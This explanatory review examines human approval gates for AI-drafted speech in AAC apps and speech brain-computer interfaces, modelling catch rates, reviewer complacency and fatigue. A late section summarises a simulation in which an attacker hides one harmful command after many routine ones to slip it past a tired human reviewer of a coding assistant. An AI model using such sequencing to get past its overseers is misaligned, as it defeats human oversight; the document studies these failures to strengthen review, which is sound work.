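# Human approval gates for AI-assisted speech and how reliably they catch errors

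## What a human approval gate for AI-assisted speech is

An approval gate is a step that holds an AI-generated output until a person releases it. In AI-assisted speech, the output is a sentence that a machine will say aloud, often for someone who cannot speak. In *SocializeChat*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example from a tool they designed for older people with speech impairments. A visitor mentions a trip to the park and asks whether the user would like to go. The software transcribes the question and finds a stored memory about fishing and stargazing there, and ChatGPT drafts four replies. All four begin with "Sure". One is a polite remark about liking parks, and another recalls fishing with old friends. The user must pick a reply before it becomes the answer.

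At the gate, the user can release the draft as it is (approve), change it first (modify), or discard it (decline). In the designers' hypothetical scenario, a user who likes the line about fishing only has to select it. A user who would rather stay at home can tap a "Disagree" tag, which makes the model rewrite the replies, or ignore all four and type. The scenario shows that a gate can leave the final decision with the user and still make agreeing easier than disagreeing.

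Without the gate, the same model could answer the visitor directly, and the user would have to interrupt to stop it. If she is tired, distracted or slow to reach the button, the ungated device speaks anyway, while the gated one stays silent. Even if she does interrupt, the visitor has already heard "Sure". In *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues discuss a planned technology that goes further, in which AI agents attend a meeting in a person's place and talk for them, so the person can review the conversation only afterwards.

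Some designs put the human choice before the sentence is written. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024) describes EEGChat, a system in which the user selects a keyword with brain signals and a language model expands it into a full sentence for a synthetic voice. The user chooses the direction of the reply, but this cannot count as approving the sentence because its wording does not exist yet.

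An approval gate also has to keep listeners from seeing a draft, as well as hearing it, until the user accepts it. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports on three months in which the lead author, who has a speech impairment, used a model trained on his own past messages. Its suggestions appeared after his cursor and were added to his text only when he tapped them. But he usually communicates by showing people his phone, and friends who read along as he typed sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it.

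### The people and the machines

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is the set of tools and methods that people use when they cannot rely on natural speech. Beneteau and colleagues cite an estimate that this group makes up 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the population. The group includes people with autism, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyzes the muscles. Some type into an ordinary phone app that reads the text aloud. Others pick out letters with a joystick, a head-controlled mouse, a switch or their eyes.

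AAC software has long guessed the next letter or word. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) describes guessing the whole utterance as the field's "holy grail" and says large language models may be able to do it. Users who compose a sentence letter by letter already know what is in it, so they mainly have to check for typing slips and odd pronunciations. When the software supplies a finished sentence, they have to read it and compare it with an intention that may still be half formed.

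A speech brain-computer interface (speech BCI) turns neural signals into text or a synthetic voice. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a system that produces both. Electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements record activity while a man with advanced ALS tries to talk. Software estimates a speech sound every 80 milliseconds, and language models turn the sounds into words on a screen. At the end of the sentence, the system plays it in a synthetic version of his own voice. If a system like this has an approval gate, it comes after the words appear on the screen and before the voice speaks them. Other decoders, such as the one in *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface*, produce sound rather than text, so the user has no written draft to check unless the designers add one.

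A drafting tool such as SocializeChat proposes something the user might like to say, while the decoder in a speech BCI estimates what the user is already trying to say, and its typical error is a wrong word. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) reported that its decoder got 23.8 percent of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and later decoders have done better. Speech BCIs are also starting to be used outside the laboratory. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who uses one on his own and selects on-screen buttons by looking at them.

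### Who is checking, and against what

In all these cases the reviewer is also the speaker. A speaker-reviewer checks a draft against what they mean to say, because listeners will take the words as the speaker's own. An outside reviewer mainly checks facts or compliance with rules in words that a machine or another person will speak. Suppose a robot in a hotel lobby drafts the sentence "The pharmacy is open until nine", and a remote operator has to approve it. The operator can look up the opening hours, but there is nowhere to look up whether the woman in the park example wants to go out.

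The speaker and an outside reviewer catch different faults, so neither can replace the other. Weinberg and colleagues report that the personalized model sometimes brought up the lead author's religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at work or chatting about the weekend. Even if these mentions were accurate and sounded like him, they were wrong for that listener at that moment, and only he could know that. An outside reviewer looking for false or harmful content would have had no reason to stop them. But a speaker can also sincerely mean a sentence that is false, and an outside reviewer with the right records would catch it.

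However, what a speaker means is less fixed than a fact. The same author once accepted a suggestion that accurately completed his description of a study, although he had not planned to say it. It would be odd to call that a missed error. When the speaker is the reviewer, a draft is faulty if they would not stand behind it after understanding it. This test is looser than whether they had the words in mind beforehand, and much harder for a researcher to apply.

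### How review fails, and how to count the failures

Automation complacency and automation bias both weaken review. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it usually works. After a week of good suggestions, for example, a user might read only the first three words of the next one before tapping it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other available evidence, as when a user accepts a draft that says Thursday even though the visitor said Tuesday. The two overlap in practice because a person who trusts the system soon stops looking for evidence against it.

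Research on both comes largely from outside reviewers. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) review the problem for doctors who use decision-support software. They write that people are least likely to catch the software's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. The review was not about AAC users, but they seem to face similar conditions. In conversation, they have to listen, operate the device and judge a draft at the same time, and Frisch and colleagues conjecture that users may accept longer predictions more often as they tire.

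Measuring how well a gate works requires three terms. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer corrects or declines. A user who stops eight of ten faulty drafts has a catch rate of 80 percent. A false rejection occurs when the reviewer declines or needlessly changes a sound output, as when a user discards a good "Yes, please" and types the same thing by hand. The approval rate is the share of all outputs, sound or faulty, that the reviewer releases unchanged. If 83 of 100 drafts go out unchanged, the approval rate is 83 percent.

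The approval rate is the easiest of these to log and the least informative. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer falsely rejects. Then

approval rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

If 10 of 100 drafts are faulty, a careful reviewer might stop 8 of them and wrongly reject 9 of the 90 sound ones, approving 83 drafts in total. A poor reviewer who stops only 1 faulty draft and rejects 16 sound ones also approves 83, but 9 of those are faulty, compared with 2 for the careful reviewer. When faults are rare, the approval rate changes little with the catch rate. If 10 percent of drafts are faulty and the share of sound drafts rejected stays constant, going from catching no faults to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only 10 percentage points.

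In the user study of SocializeChat, 16 participants customized the suggestions 2.0 times on average, in conversations of about 16 rounds. Xiang and colleagues interpret the low number as a sign that the drafts fitted. The participants' ratings support this interpretation, as 11 of the 16 called the suggestions mostly or perfectly matched. But the number would also be low if users accepted slightly wrong suggestions because changing them was too much trouble, and the count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

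### Why speech is a hard case

A person who asks a question aloud expects an answer almost at once. Frisch and colleagues note that natural speech runs at over 150 words a minute and some AAC interfaces at about 2, and that the conversation often moves to another topic before the AAC user can contribute. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes a practical tradeoff in which full control over one's words often conflicts with the timing of the exchange. Checking a draft delays the reply, and a sentence that was right when the model wrote it may no longer fit by the time the user finishes reading it.

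Declining suggestions is therefore harder in conversation than when editing a document. A user who rejects all four replies about the park has to start typing while the visitor waits. Brad Smith, who has ALS and a brain implant, uses an app in which the chatbot Grok suggests replies to what people around him say. "It is not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation," he says in Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*. A user in that position can reasonably approve a sentence that is slightly off, so a researcher who counts every such approval as a lapse of attention will underestimate the reviewer.

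A speaker also cannot withdraw spoken words. By the time the user corrects a sentence, the listener has heard it and perhaps reacted to it. The correction takes another turn, which the user has to compose at the same slow pace and, if the model helps, check again.

### The shortage of direct evidence

Few studies count the faulty sentences that speakers let through. To calculate a catch rate, a researcher must know which drafts were faulty, and when the speaker is the reviewer, that depends on what the speaker meant. Frisch and colleagues call measuring intent "a significant methodological challenge". Laboratory studies commonly avoid it by having participants copy fixed phrases. This makes errors easy to count, but participants are no longer putting their own thoughts into words, so these studies don't test how well speakers check a draft against what they meant.

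The speech studies mostly collect self-reports and usage logs. The supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* explains that the man who uses the speech BCI on his own rates his decoded sentences on a scale from fully correct to incorrect. His ratings are valuable because he knows better than anyone what he was trying to say, but they record only the errors he noticed. If he missed an error on the screen, he may miss it when rating the sentence too. Weinberg and colleagues logged accepted suggestions but did not directly measure the effort of reviewing them.

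Much of what follows therefore relies on other settings in which people review AI output, each of which only partly resembles speech. In one, a programming assistant proposes a software command and waits for a person to allow it, many times a day and usually in the middle of other work. As with speech, the reviewer approves repeatedly and is tempted to do so by habit, and some commands cannot be undone. But the reviewer is judging what the command will do to a computer, no listener is waiting, and the command does not express anything about the person who approves it.

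In grading tasks, a model proposes a mark or a judgment and a person confirms or changes it. Researchers can compare the result with an agreed answer, so these tasks give the clearest measure of catch rates and false rejections. However, the reviewer is an outsider, usually with time to reread, so the results show little about whether people recognize words they did not mean.

Drafted messages come closest. A doctor who approves an AI-written reply to a patient sends it in her own name to a particular reader, and the draft can be wrong in tone as well as in fact. She is partly a speaker-reviewer, but she can set the draft aside for ten minutes or check the dose in the patient's record without the patient seeing the pause.

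## How approve, modify and decline workflows operate

Suppose a man who types to speak has just had lunch at his sister's house, and she asks, "Shall I get the car?" His tablet has to capture her question, generate draft replies and display them. He then has to choose one, and the tablet has to speak it. An error can enter at any of these steps, and he can see some errors far more easily than others.

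The evidence on how users approve, modify and decline drafts comes mostly from makers describing their own products, small trials run by designers, and laboratory measurements of speech brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). It establishes the order of events well and their speed fairly well, but it seldom shows whether users noticed a bad draft.

### From the question to the spoken reply

The tablet's speech recognition may transcribe the question as "Shall I get the card?" The model then drafts "Yes please, it's on the kitchen table", which is fluent but answers a question his sister never asked. He heard her, so he can catch the mistake if he looks at the transcript or wonders why the draft mentions a table. He couldn't have spotted the mistake from a draft that read only "Yes, please", but that draft would have done no harm because it fits both questions.

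Lingraphica's *Leveraging AI in AAC to Improve Conversations* (2026) describes Conversations, a commercial app of this kind. The app transcribes what the other person says and shows the transcript with several suggested replies. It processes each statement in the context of earlier ones, so a wrongly transcribed word could keep distorting the suggested replies after the conversation has moved on.

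A reply drafted from a misheard word is harder to detect on a captioned phone call. In *How InnoCaption Uses AI*, Lee (2026) describes AI Refine, a feature of the captioned phone service he runs. The user types a word or two and taps a button, and the app writes a full sentence that fits the conversation. The user can edit the sentence before a synthetic voice reads it to the other person. But a deaf user may have only the captions to go by. If the model works from the same captions and they contain a wrong word, its draft will match the error and look right to the user.

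Even with a perfect transcript, the model can add things the speaker didn't say. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes Speak Ease, a prototype phone app for people whose speech is hard to understand. In the paper's example, a user called John says "I want to eat pizza", and the speech recognizer produces something like "A wuand…a…izza". The app shows him this text for confirmation, and GPT-4o returns four guesses at what he meant. John can also tell the app whom he is talking to and his mood. When he picks "sad" and "friend", one of the drafts is "I feel down today, maybe pizza will help." He asked for pizza in a sad tone, but the draft tells his friend how he feels. The designers' instructions to the model forbid leaving out or censoring his words, but not adding to them.

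John will see an addition if he reads to the end, because it is on the screen, but an omission leaves nothing there for him to see. If the man at lunch would rather walk home and the AI writes only replies accepting the lift, nothing on the screen mentions walking. He has to keep that idea in mind while reading several sentences that contradict it.

The way a user selects an option can also cause errors. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a man who uses a speech BCI at home presses on-screen buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second. The software also pulls his gaze cursor toward the center of nearby buttons, which reduces selection errors. This works when the buttons are separate from the text. If the drafts themselves were buttons, a user could accidentally approve a sentence by reading it slowly.

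Finally, the user approves the text but not the audio that the listener hears. Speak Ease voices the chosen sentence in a copy of the user's own voice with the selected emotion. One of the four speech-language pathologists who tried the app for Xu and colleagues found that it conveyed happy and neutral tones better than sad and angry ones. A user could therefore approve the right words and hear them spoken in the wrong tone, with no warning on the display. If the man at lunch then has to use the app to add "I meant the car", its context for that draft may include the reply about the kitchen table.

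### How much the user supplies first

The designs differ in how much the user must provide before the model writes anything. Conversations can draft replies from the transcript alone, and the user can choose to add keywords. AI Refine starts from the word or two that the user types. KWickChat, a research system that Xu and colleagues describe, uses the older model GPT-2 to build sentences from a few keywords and the preceding conversation. Speak Ease can start from the user's whole utterance, even if it is garbled.

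A user who has supplied some input can check the draft against it. If the man at lunch types "walk" and the draft reads "Yes please, bring the car round", he will probably notice the mismatch. But a draft can include his keyword and still reverse his meaning, such as "Yes please, I can't walk that far." If he only checked quickly for his word, he would approve this draft.

Lee writes that his company tried many language models to find output that sounded natural and stayed true to the user's intent without adding ideas. He gives no figure for how often the output meets that standard. Some additions are unavoidable, because one word can be expanded into many different sentences. He also reports that Deaf users can type the way they would communicate in American Sign Language and get complete English sentences back, which means they are reviewing a translation as well as an expansion.

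In published results, KWickChat saves about 71 percent of keystrokes. This is a large gain for someone who types with great effort, but the figure doesn't include the time spent reading the result or any errors the reader misses.

### What each choice costs

Approving usually takes one tap. To modify a reply in Conversations, the user can ask for new ones, add a keyword or select an intent such as agreeing or asking a question. Xiang and colleagues gave SocializeChat tags that work in much the same way, including "Hesitant", "Considerate" and "Disagree". Controls like these save typing, but the user has to wait for new replies and read them.

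That second reading has to cover the whole sentence, since a model that rewrites one part may change another. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* cites research showing that AI writing aids can shift a text's meaning toward more conventional statements and flatten its style. For example, a model asked to make a joke more hesitant may also remove the humor.

Editing a draft by hand is the surest way to modify it, but it brings back the slow typing that the software was meant to avoid. Xu and colleagues put AAC typing at 1 to 25 words a minute, depending on the person and the device. At 10 words a minute, an eight-word sentence takes 48 seconds. A user who declines every draft also spends those 48 seconds typing, without speaking.

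A little arithmetic shows when the drafts are worth having. Let *R* be the time the user spends waiting for and reading them, *T* the time to type the sentence instead, and *s* the chance that one of the drafts is good enough. With drafts, a reply takes *R* + (1 − *s*)*T* on average, ignoring the tap. Without them it takes *T*. The drafts save time only if

*R* < *sT*.

If waiting for and reading a set of drafts takes 12 seconds, a person who needs 48 seconds to type the sentence saves time overall when more than a quarter of the sets contain a usable draft. Someone who types at 25 words a minute needs about 19 seconds, so they save time only when more than roughly 60 percent of the sets contain one. This fits what one of the pathologists told Xu and colleagues about reading through suggestions: "Sometimes it's just faster just to type it."

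But the user decides after reading, when the 12 seconds have already passed. The choice is then between a tap and 48 seconds of typing, so a draft that is slightly off becomes attractive even to someone who would never have written it. The design therefore favors approval, even of wrong drafts, and does so most for the slowest typists, who also gain the most from the drafts.

Lingraphica's own test gives a rough idea of the difference in time. Thirteen people with communication impairments took an average of 15 seconds to complete a conversation with the Conversations app, compared with 1 minute 14 seconds using the company's icons, typing and drawing tools. The company also says that every user completed the conversation with the new app, while 56 percent did with the older tools. Some participants may not have tried both, because 56 percent is not a possible share of 13 people (seven would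 be 54 percent and eight would be 62 percent).

The test measured speed and completion, but not whether the replies were what the users meant. Hasty approval of wrong replies would also have shortened the conversations. Lingraphica selected participants for strong comprehension and reading, among other abilities, so they were probably better at checking drafts than many potential users of the app. Users who read well can read the suggestion aloud themselves instead of having the device speak it, which gives them a second chance to check it.

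### Speech BCIs that show the words first

A speech BCI that displays text can offer the same three choices. The home system shows each word about 160 to 240 milliseconds after the man tries to say it. When he stops, the software decodes the entire sentence again, and a large language model helps rank the candidate versions. This final pass takes a median of 1.8 seconds with the newer of the study's two decoders, and more than 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or longer. The finished sentence can differ from the words he watched appear, so he has to read it again even if he followed along.

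He can then correct the sentence by gaze or with a cursor that he moves by imagining hand movements. Having the computer speak the sentence is optional. If it does, the listener hears any error he hasn't already corrected, and correcting it afterward fixes only the written record.

When he copied sentences from a screen, the best version of the decoder got 0.8 percent of words wrong. Of 183,060 sentences in his own conversation, he rated only 53.3 percent as right the first time, corrected 12.9 percent, and left 26.1 percent as mostly correct. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the study's headline figure of 92 percent "at least mostly correct" includes the sentences he had corrected.

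In daily life, having a working correction screen did not lead him to correct most of the errors he knew about. He corrected a little over a quarter of the sentences that were not right at first, and the corrections were mostly small, changing about one word in eight. He may have left the others because the errors didn't matter, because the listener had understood, or because fixing them was too much work. The correction tool also did not exist for part of the period.

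Some of the uncorrected sentences would look fine to anyone else, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated as mostly correct. The language model favors likely sequences of words, so its mistakes tend to read naturally. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, describe a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness to the neural signal. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, accept the concern but argue that current decoders are inaccurate enough that language models bring the text closer to what the user meant. Both can be true, since the model reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones harder to spot.

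Sankaran and colleagues suggest several ways to modify a decoded sentence without a keyboard. The system could list its next-best guesses, let the user spell out a word by attempting to write it, or have them repeat the sentence and combine the evidence from both attempts. For approval, they recommend a signal that the decoder cannot easily confuse with speech, such as an attempted hand movement. If the user approved by trying to say "yes", a decoder that had just misread the sentence could misread the approval too.

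The workload also depends on how accurate the decoder is. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier text system got 2.5 percent of words wrong in copying and 3.7 percent in conversation. Decoders for silent or tonal speech are much less accurate. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports word error rates between 26 and 54 percent, with a 125,000-word vocabulary, for people who only imagined saying the sentences. The Mandarin system in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* got about 27 percent of characters wrong even with a language model. At that rate, an eight-word sentence contains about two errors, so reviewing it involves editing it.

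### Speech BCIs that speak at once

Other systems produce sound while the person is still trying to talk. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes one that turns neural signals into a voice in under 10 milliseconds, fast enough for the user to hear himself and adjust, as in ordinary speech. He can also vary his pace and intonation, but he has no draft to approve.

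The drawback is that this voice is hard to understand. Listeners who wrote down what it said got a median of 43.75 percent of words wrong, according to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, though they were right 94 percent of the time when they only had to match the recording to one of six sentences. The gap suggests that the voice is much easier to follow for someone who already knows roughly what to expect. The speaker knows exactly what he meant to say, so he may hear his sentence as clearer than it was and see no need to repeat it.

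A streaming system can also be slower than it first appears. One decoder reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. It works in steps of 80 milliseconds, but He and colleagues report that its first sound comes 1.12 seconds after it detects an attempt to speak. The user can't review the output during that delay, because the computer is still working out the words and there is no finished sentence to judge. Sankaran and colleagues note that users of such systems may have to correct an error with a further phrase. If listeners misunderstand nearly half the words, they may misunderstand the correction too.

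Some systems both display the user's words and speak them. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* describes a 68-year-old woman who used one such system, with a wireless implant from Paradromics, to talk with her grandchildren on the phone. The article gives no delay or error rate and does not say whether the computer waited for her approval before speaking.

The same implant shows a risk at the capture stage. The company's chief executive said that the device picks up words when its user tries to say them, imagines them or only listens to them. In News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the company's chief scientist says researchers can distinguish the three in the recordings. In everyday use, the software would have to do so reliably, or it could speak words the user had only heard.

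### Robots that speak an operator's lines

The same steps are easier to time on a robot with a remote operator, because the operator is usually not disabled and works at an ordinary computer. The operator also reviews speech that is not their own.

In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people talk to a robot that answered questions about a university building and accepted packages. For half of them, a hidden operator typed the answers and the robot read them aloud. For the other half, a language model answered, with a delay added to imitate typing. The delay was one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, or about 13 seconds for a 40-character line. With the human operator, each exchange in the question-and-answer task took about 22 seconds, including the time the participant spent talking.

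When asked why they thought a human or an AI was behind the robot, 30 of the 34 people cited slow responses at least once. The researchers had also tried letting operators speak their answers, which would have been faster, but speech recognition introduced errors into the text before the robot read it aloud, so they went back to typing. An approval step after transcription might have caught those errors, but it would have used up some of the time saved.

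Picking from prepared lines is faster than typing. In *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (2018), participants gave spoken orders to a robot exploring a house, and a hidden operator replied as the robot in a chat window. The operator typed freely in the first experiment. In the second, the operator had buttons for common replies and templates for replies that included a number or object. The two sides exchanged 128.6 utterances per 20-minute session with typing and 190.9 with buttons. The same person played the operator in both experiments, so practice may explain some of the gain.

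The buttons covered all but 11 of 926 exchanges. In those 11, the operator had to use a general reply such as "I'm not sure what you are asking me to do". But the task was narrow, with people mostly telling a robot to move, turn and take pictures. A fixed set of lines would run out sooner with a hotel guest or a relative at lunch, who can say far more kinds of things.

Neither experiment had an operator approve AI-written drafts, so the time approval takes has to be inferred. It should be faster than typing, since an operator can read a short line in a few seconds and release it with one press. It may still be slower than using buttons that play lines someone has already checked, because operators learn what each button says but have to read every new draft. An operator who grows complacent and approves drafts without reading them will work as fast as with buttons, but will release lines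 that nobody has checked.

### One draft or several, and what happens if nobody acts

SocializeChat and Speak Ease offer four drafts at a time. Having several makes it more likely that one fits, and the differences between them can show the user what choice they are making, for example if two drafts accept an invitation and two refuse it. But four drafts take longer to read, and they give no protection if they all rest on the same misheard question. The user may also pick the best draft without asking whether any of them is right. AI Refine produces a single sentence, which makes it clearer that the user has to judge whether it is right, but leaves them with more to do if it isn't.

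The size of the unit under review also matters. Weinberg and colleagues found partial suggestions, which continue a sentence without finishing it, crucial for the lead author's own use. They let him control where the sentence was going and still saved him effort. With partial suggestions, an error in the third word is easy to see and reject early, but he has to make many more decisions. Reviewing a sentence at a time requires fewer decisions but more memory. Reviewing a whole turn requires only one decision, so a single tap applies to everything in it. The home BCI user often ran several sentences together before stopping. His longest correctly decoded utterance had 215 words, but longer utterances were less likely to be entirely correct.

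Designers also have to decide what happens if the reviewer does nothing. The device could stay silent, or it could play the draft after a countdown unless the user stops it. A countdown would keep the conversation moving, but it replaces the user's approval with a veto. Someone reading the log later could not tell whether the user agreed with the draft or tried to stop it and failed to press the button in time.

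In the robot experiments, people who got no reply tended to assume that something had gone wrong and gave another order, which left the operator with two to handle. To prevent this, the operator sent a short message such as "processing…" while deciding. Frisch and colleagues similarly propose that AI in AAC predict the small interjections, like "hmm" and "yeah", that show a person is following. They argue that researchers should judge turn-taking by how quickly users respond and how often they manage to take a turn, as well as by the accuracy of the text.

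Some of these interjections are unsafe to automate. If the tablet says "yeah" while the man at lunch is still reading his drafts, his sister will take that as his answer and go and get the car. A phrase he chose in advance, such as "Give me a moment", would give him the same time without answering her question.

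## Models of how errors pass an approval gate

When the man at lunch taps a draft, the tablet records that he approved it but not whether he read it. Simple arithmetic shows how many faulty drafts get past a reviewer like him and how little anyone can learn about those misses from the record of taps. The models that explain why reviewers miss faults come from psychology, economics and computer security. In most of the experiments behind these models, people looked for shapes or tumors in pictures, and none of the experiments measured people approving drafts of their own speech.

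### Counting what gets through

Suppose a device produces *N* drafts. Let *e* be the share that is faulty, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate (*p*, *c* and *r* in the earlier formula). The device produces *N·e* faulty drafts and the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of them, so

faulty drafts spoken = *N·e*·(1 − *d*).

In these letters, the earlier formula reads

approval rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*).

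Both formulas treat every modification as either a correction or a false rejection. This overstates the gate's effectiveness, because a user may change the wrong word in a faulty draft or ask the model for a new version, which may contain a new error.

If a reviewer sees 1,000 drafts with *e* = 5%, *d* = 30% and *f* = 2%, 50 of them are faulty, and she stops 15 of those and approves 35. She also stops 19 of the 950 sound drafts and approves 931, so she approves 966 in all, or 96.6%. A perfect reviewer whose device gets 3.4% of drafts wrong would have the same approval rate without speaking any of the 34 faulty drafts. A high approval rate therefore does not by itself show that review is careless.

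The approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate, *d*, if someone knows the error rate, *e*, from another source. A reviewer cannot catch more faulty drafts than she stops, so *d* is at most (1 − approval rate)/*e*. If 5 percent of drafts are faulty, an approval rate of 96.6 percent is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 68 percent. An approval rate of 99.5 percent means she caught at most a tenth of the faulty drafts, although she may have noticed faults in others and approved them anyway.

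Unnoticed errors also distort people's view of the system. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and peer review, Naito (2026) points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe, which number *N·e·d*. In the example, the reviewer sees 15 faults and misses 35. If her catch rate drops to 10 percent, she sees 5 and misses 45. The log then shows fewer corrections, as it would if the drafts had improved.

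Naito adds that failures increase when volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If a new device lets a user say 400 sentences a day instead of 100, with half the error rate and the same catch rate, she will speak twice as many faulty sentences. That is probably worthwhile in ordinary conversation, because she also says four times as much, but less so if the extra sentences are instructions to a nurse.

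### Why better drafts can mean fewer catches

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If reviewing drafts works the same way, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors when the generator makes fewer of them.

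Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else. A reviewer who shifts in this way catches fewer errors and wrongly rejects fewer sound drafts, and both effects raise the approval rate. The shift is partly sensible, since a vague doubt about a draft is usually unfounded when nearly all drafts are sound. The average shift was large, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

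When errors become rarer, fewer can get through in total even if the catch rate falls. Per 1,000 displays, people in the experiment that Kunar and colleagues cite would have missed 35 of 500 targets at the higher target rate and 3 of 10 at the lower one. The total falls as long as the miss rate, 1 − *d*, grows by a smaller factor than *e* shrinks. If *e* drops from 5 to 1 percent and *d* from 70 to 40 percent, the number of faulty drafts spoken per 1,000 falls from 15 to 6. If *e* drops only to 4 percent and *d* to 50 percent, the number rises to 20.

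The miss rate also cannot exceed 100 percent. If a reviewer misses 30 percent of faults, and a new generator makes less than 30 percent as many faults as the old one, fewer faults will get through even if she stops reading altogether. The risk is that a small improvement in the generator causes a large drop in checking.

The low-prevalence effect alone seems unlikely to cause such a drop, because Caruso and colleagues found that bigger differences in prevalence went with bigger shifts. A change in trust might cause it. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI of varying quality to judge applicants' mathematical skills from their résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the poorer AI.

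Whether this applies to speech may depend on feedback. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for settings where people seldom find out. In related tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the shift can reverse, and as clear cases become rare, people start to count borderline ones. A speaker gets patchy feedback, because a listener's confusion can reveal a bad sentence, but a fluent, wrong sentence may get a normal reply. A speaker who takes normal replies as confirmation may become less suspicious, while one who learns little from them may become fussier and reject drafts that are only slightly off in tone. Those rejections can be legitimate when the reviewer is also the speaker.

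Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence. If they are right, conversation may give some protection, because a person's mind has less opportunity to wander while she waits to answer her sister than while she works through hundreds of images. But her attention may be on her sister rather than on the draft.

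### When more review makes a system less safe

Even if the share of faulty drafts stays the same, a reviewer may get worse simply because there are so many to check. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a programming assistant that can run commands on a computer. Software gives each proposed command a risk score, runs the low-scoring ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The simulated reviewer's catch rate depends only on *n*, the number of requests so far:

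catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous command up to request *C*, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60 percent of dangerous commands at the 45th request and 20 percent from the 65th onward.

Turan applied the formula to 125 hand-labeled commands. With a capacity of 25, sending every command to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. The safest setting sent 64 percent of the commands and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72 percent of the commands and cut the share of dangerous ones that got through from 39 to 22 percent. At these settings, the software ran some dangerous commands without asking, but the reviewer was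 fresher for the rest.

Turan's result comes from a simulation, and Turan says it follows from the assumed fatigue. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, never recovers from fatigue, never rejects a harmless command, and catches subtle dangers as easily as obvious ones. About two-thirds of the test commands were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The closest evidence from working reviewers concerns time rather than fatigue. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

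Turan's result also requires software that can tell risky commands from harmless ones. In the formula, even an exhausted reviewer has a 20 percent chance of catching a dangerous command, whereas nobody catches one that runs automatically. If the software chose at random which commands to send for review, sending all of them would be safest. Sending fewer helps only because the commands that skip review are mostly harmless, so the dangerous ones reach the reviewer sooner, when the reviewer is less tired.

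A serious obstacle to applying the model to speech is that picking out the risky drafts requires knowing which ones differ from what the user means, which is what her review is meant to establish. A speech BCI can at least compare the candidate sentences it decoded to measure how close the choice was, but a drafting tool has no such signal about what she would like to say. If a draft skipped review, the device would also be speaking in her name without her consent.

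The order of requests also matters. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one harmful command after a series of routine ones. When the software sent 88 percent of the routine commands for review, a series of 50 got the harmful command past the reviewer 40 percent of the time. This can happen in speech without an attacker, because a user may approve dozens of greetings and remarks about the weather before reaching a sentence about her medication. Nobody knows how many approvals it takes to tire a speaker.

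### Why vigilance costs more as the AI improves

Reviewers may also check less because they seldom find errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which it costs an employer more to keep an AI's supervisors vigilant as the AI improves. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

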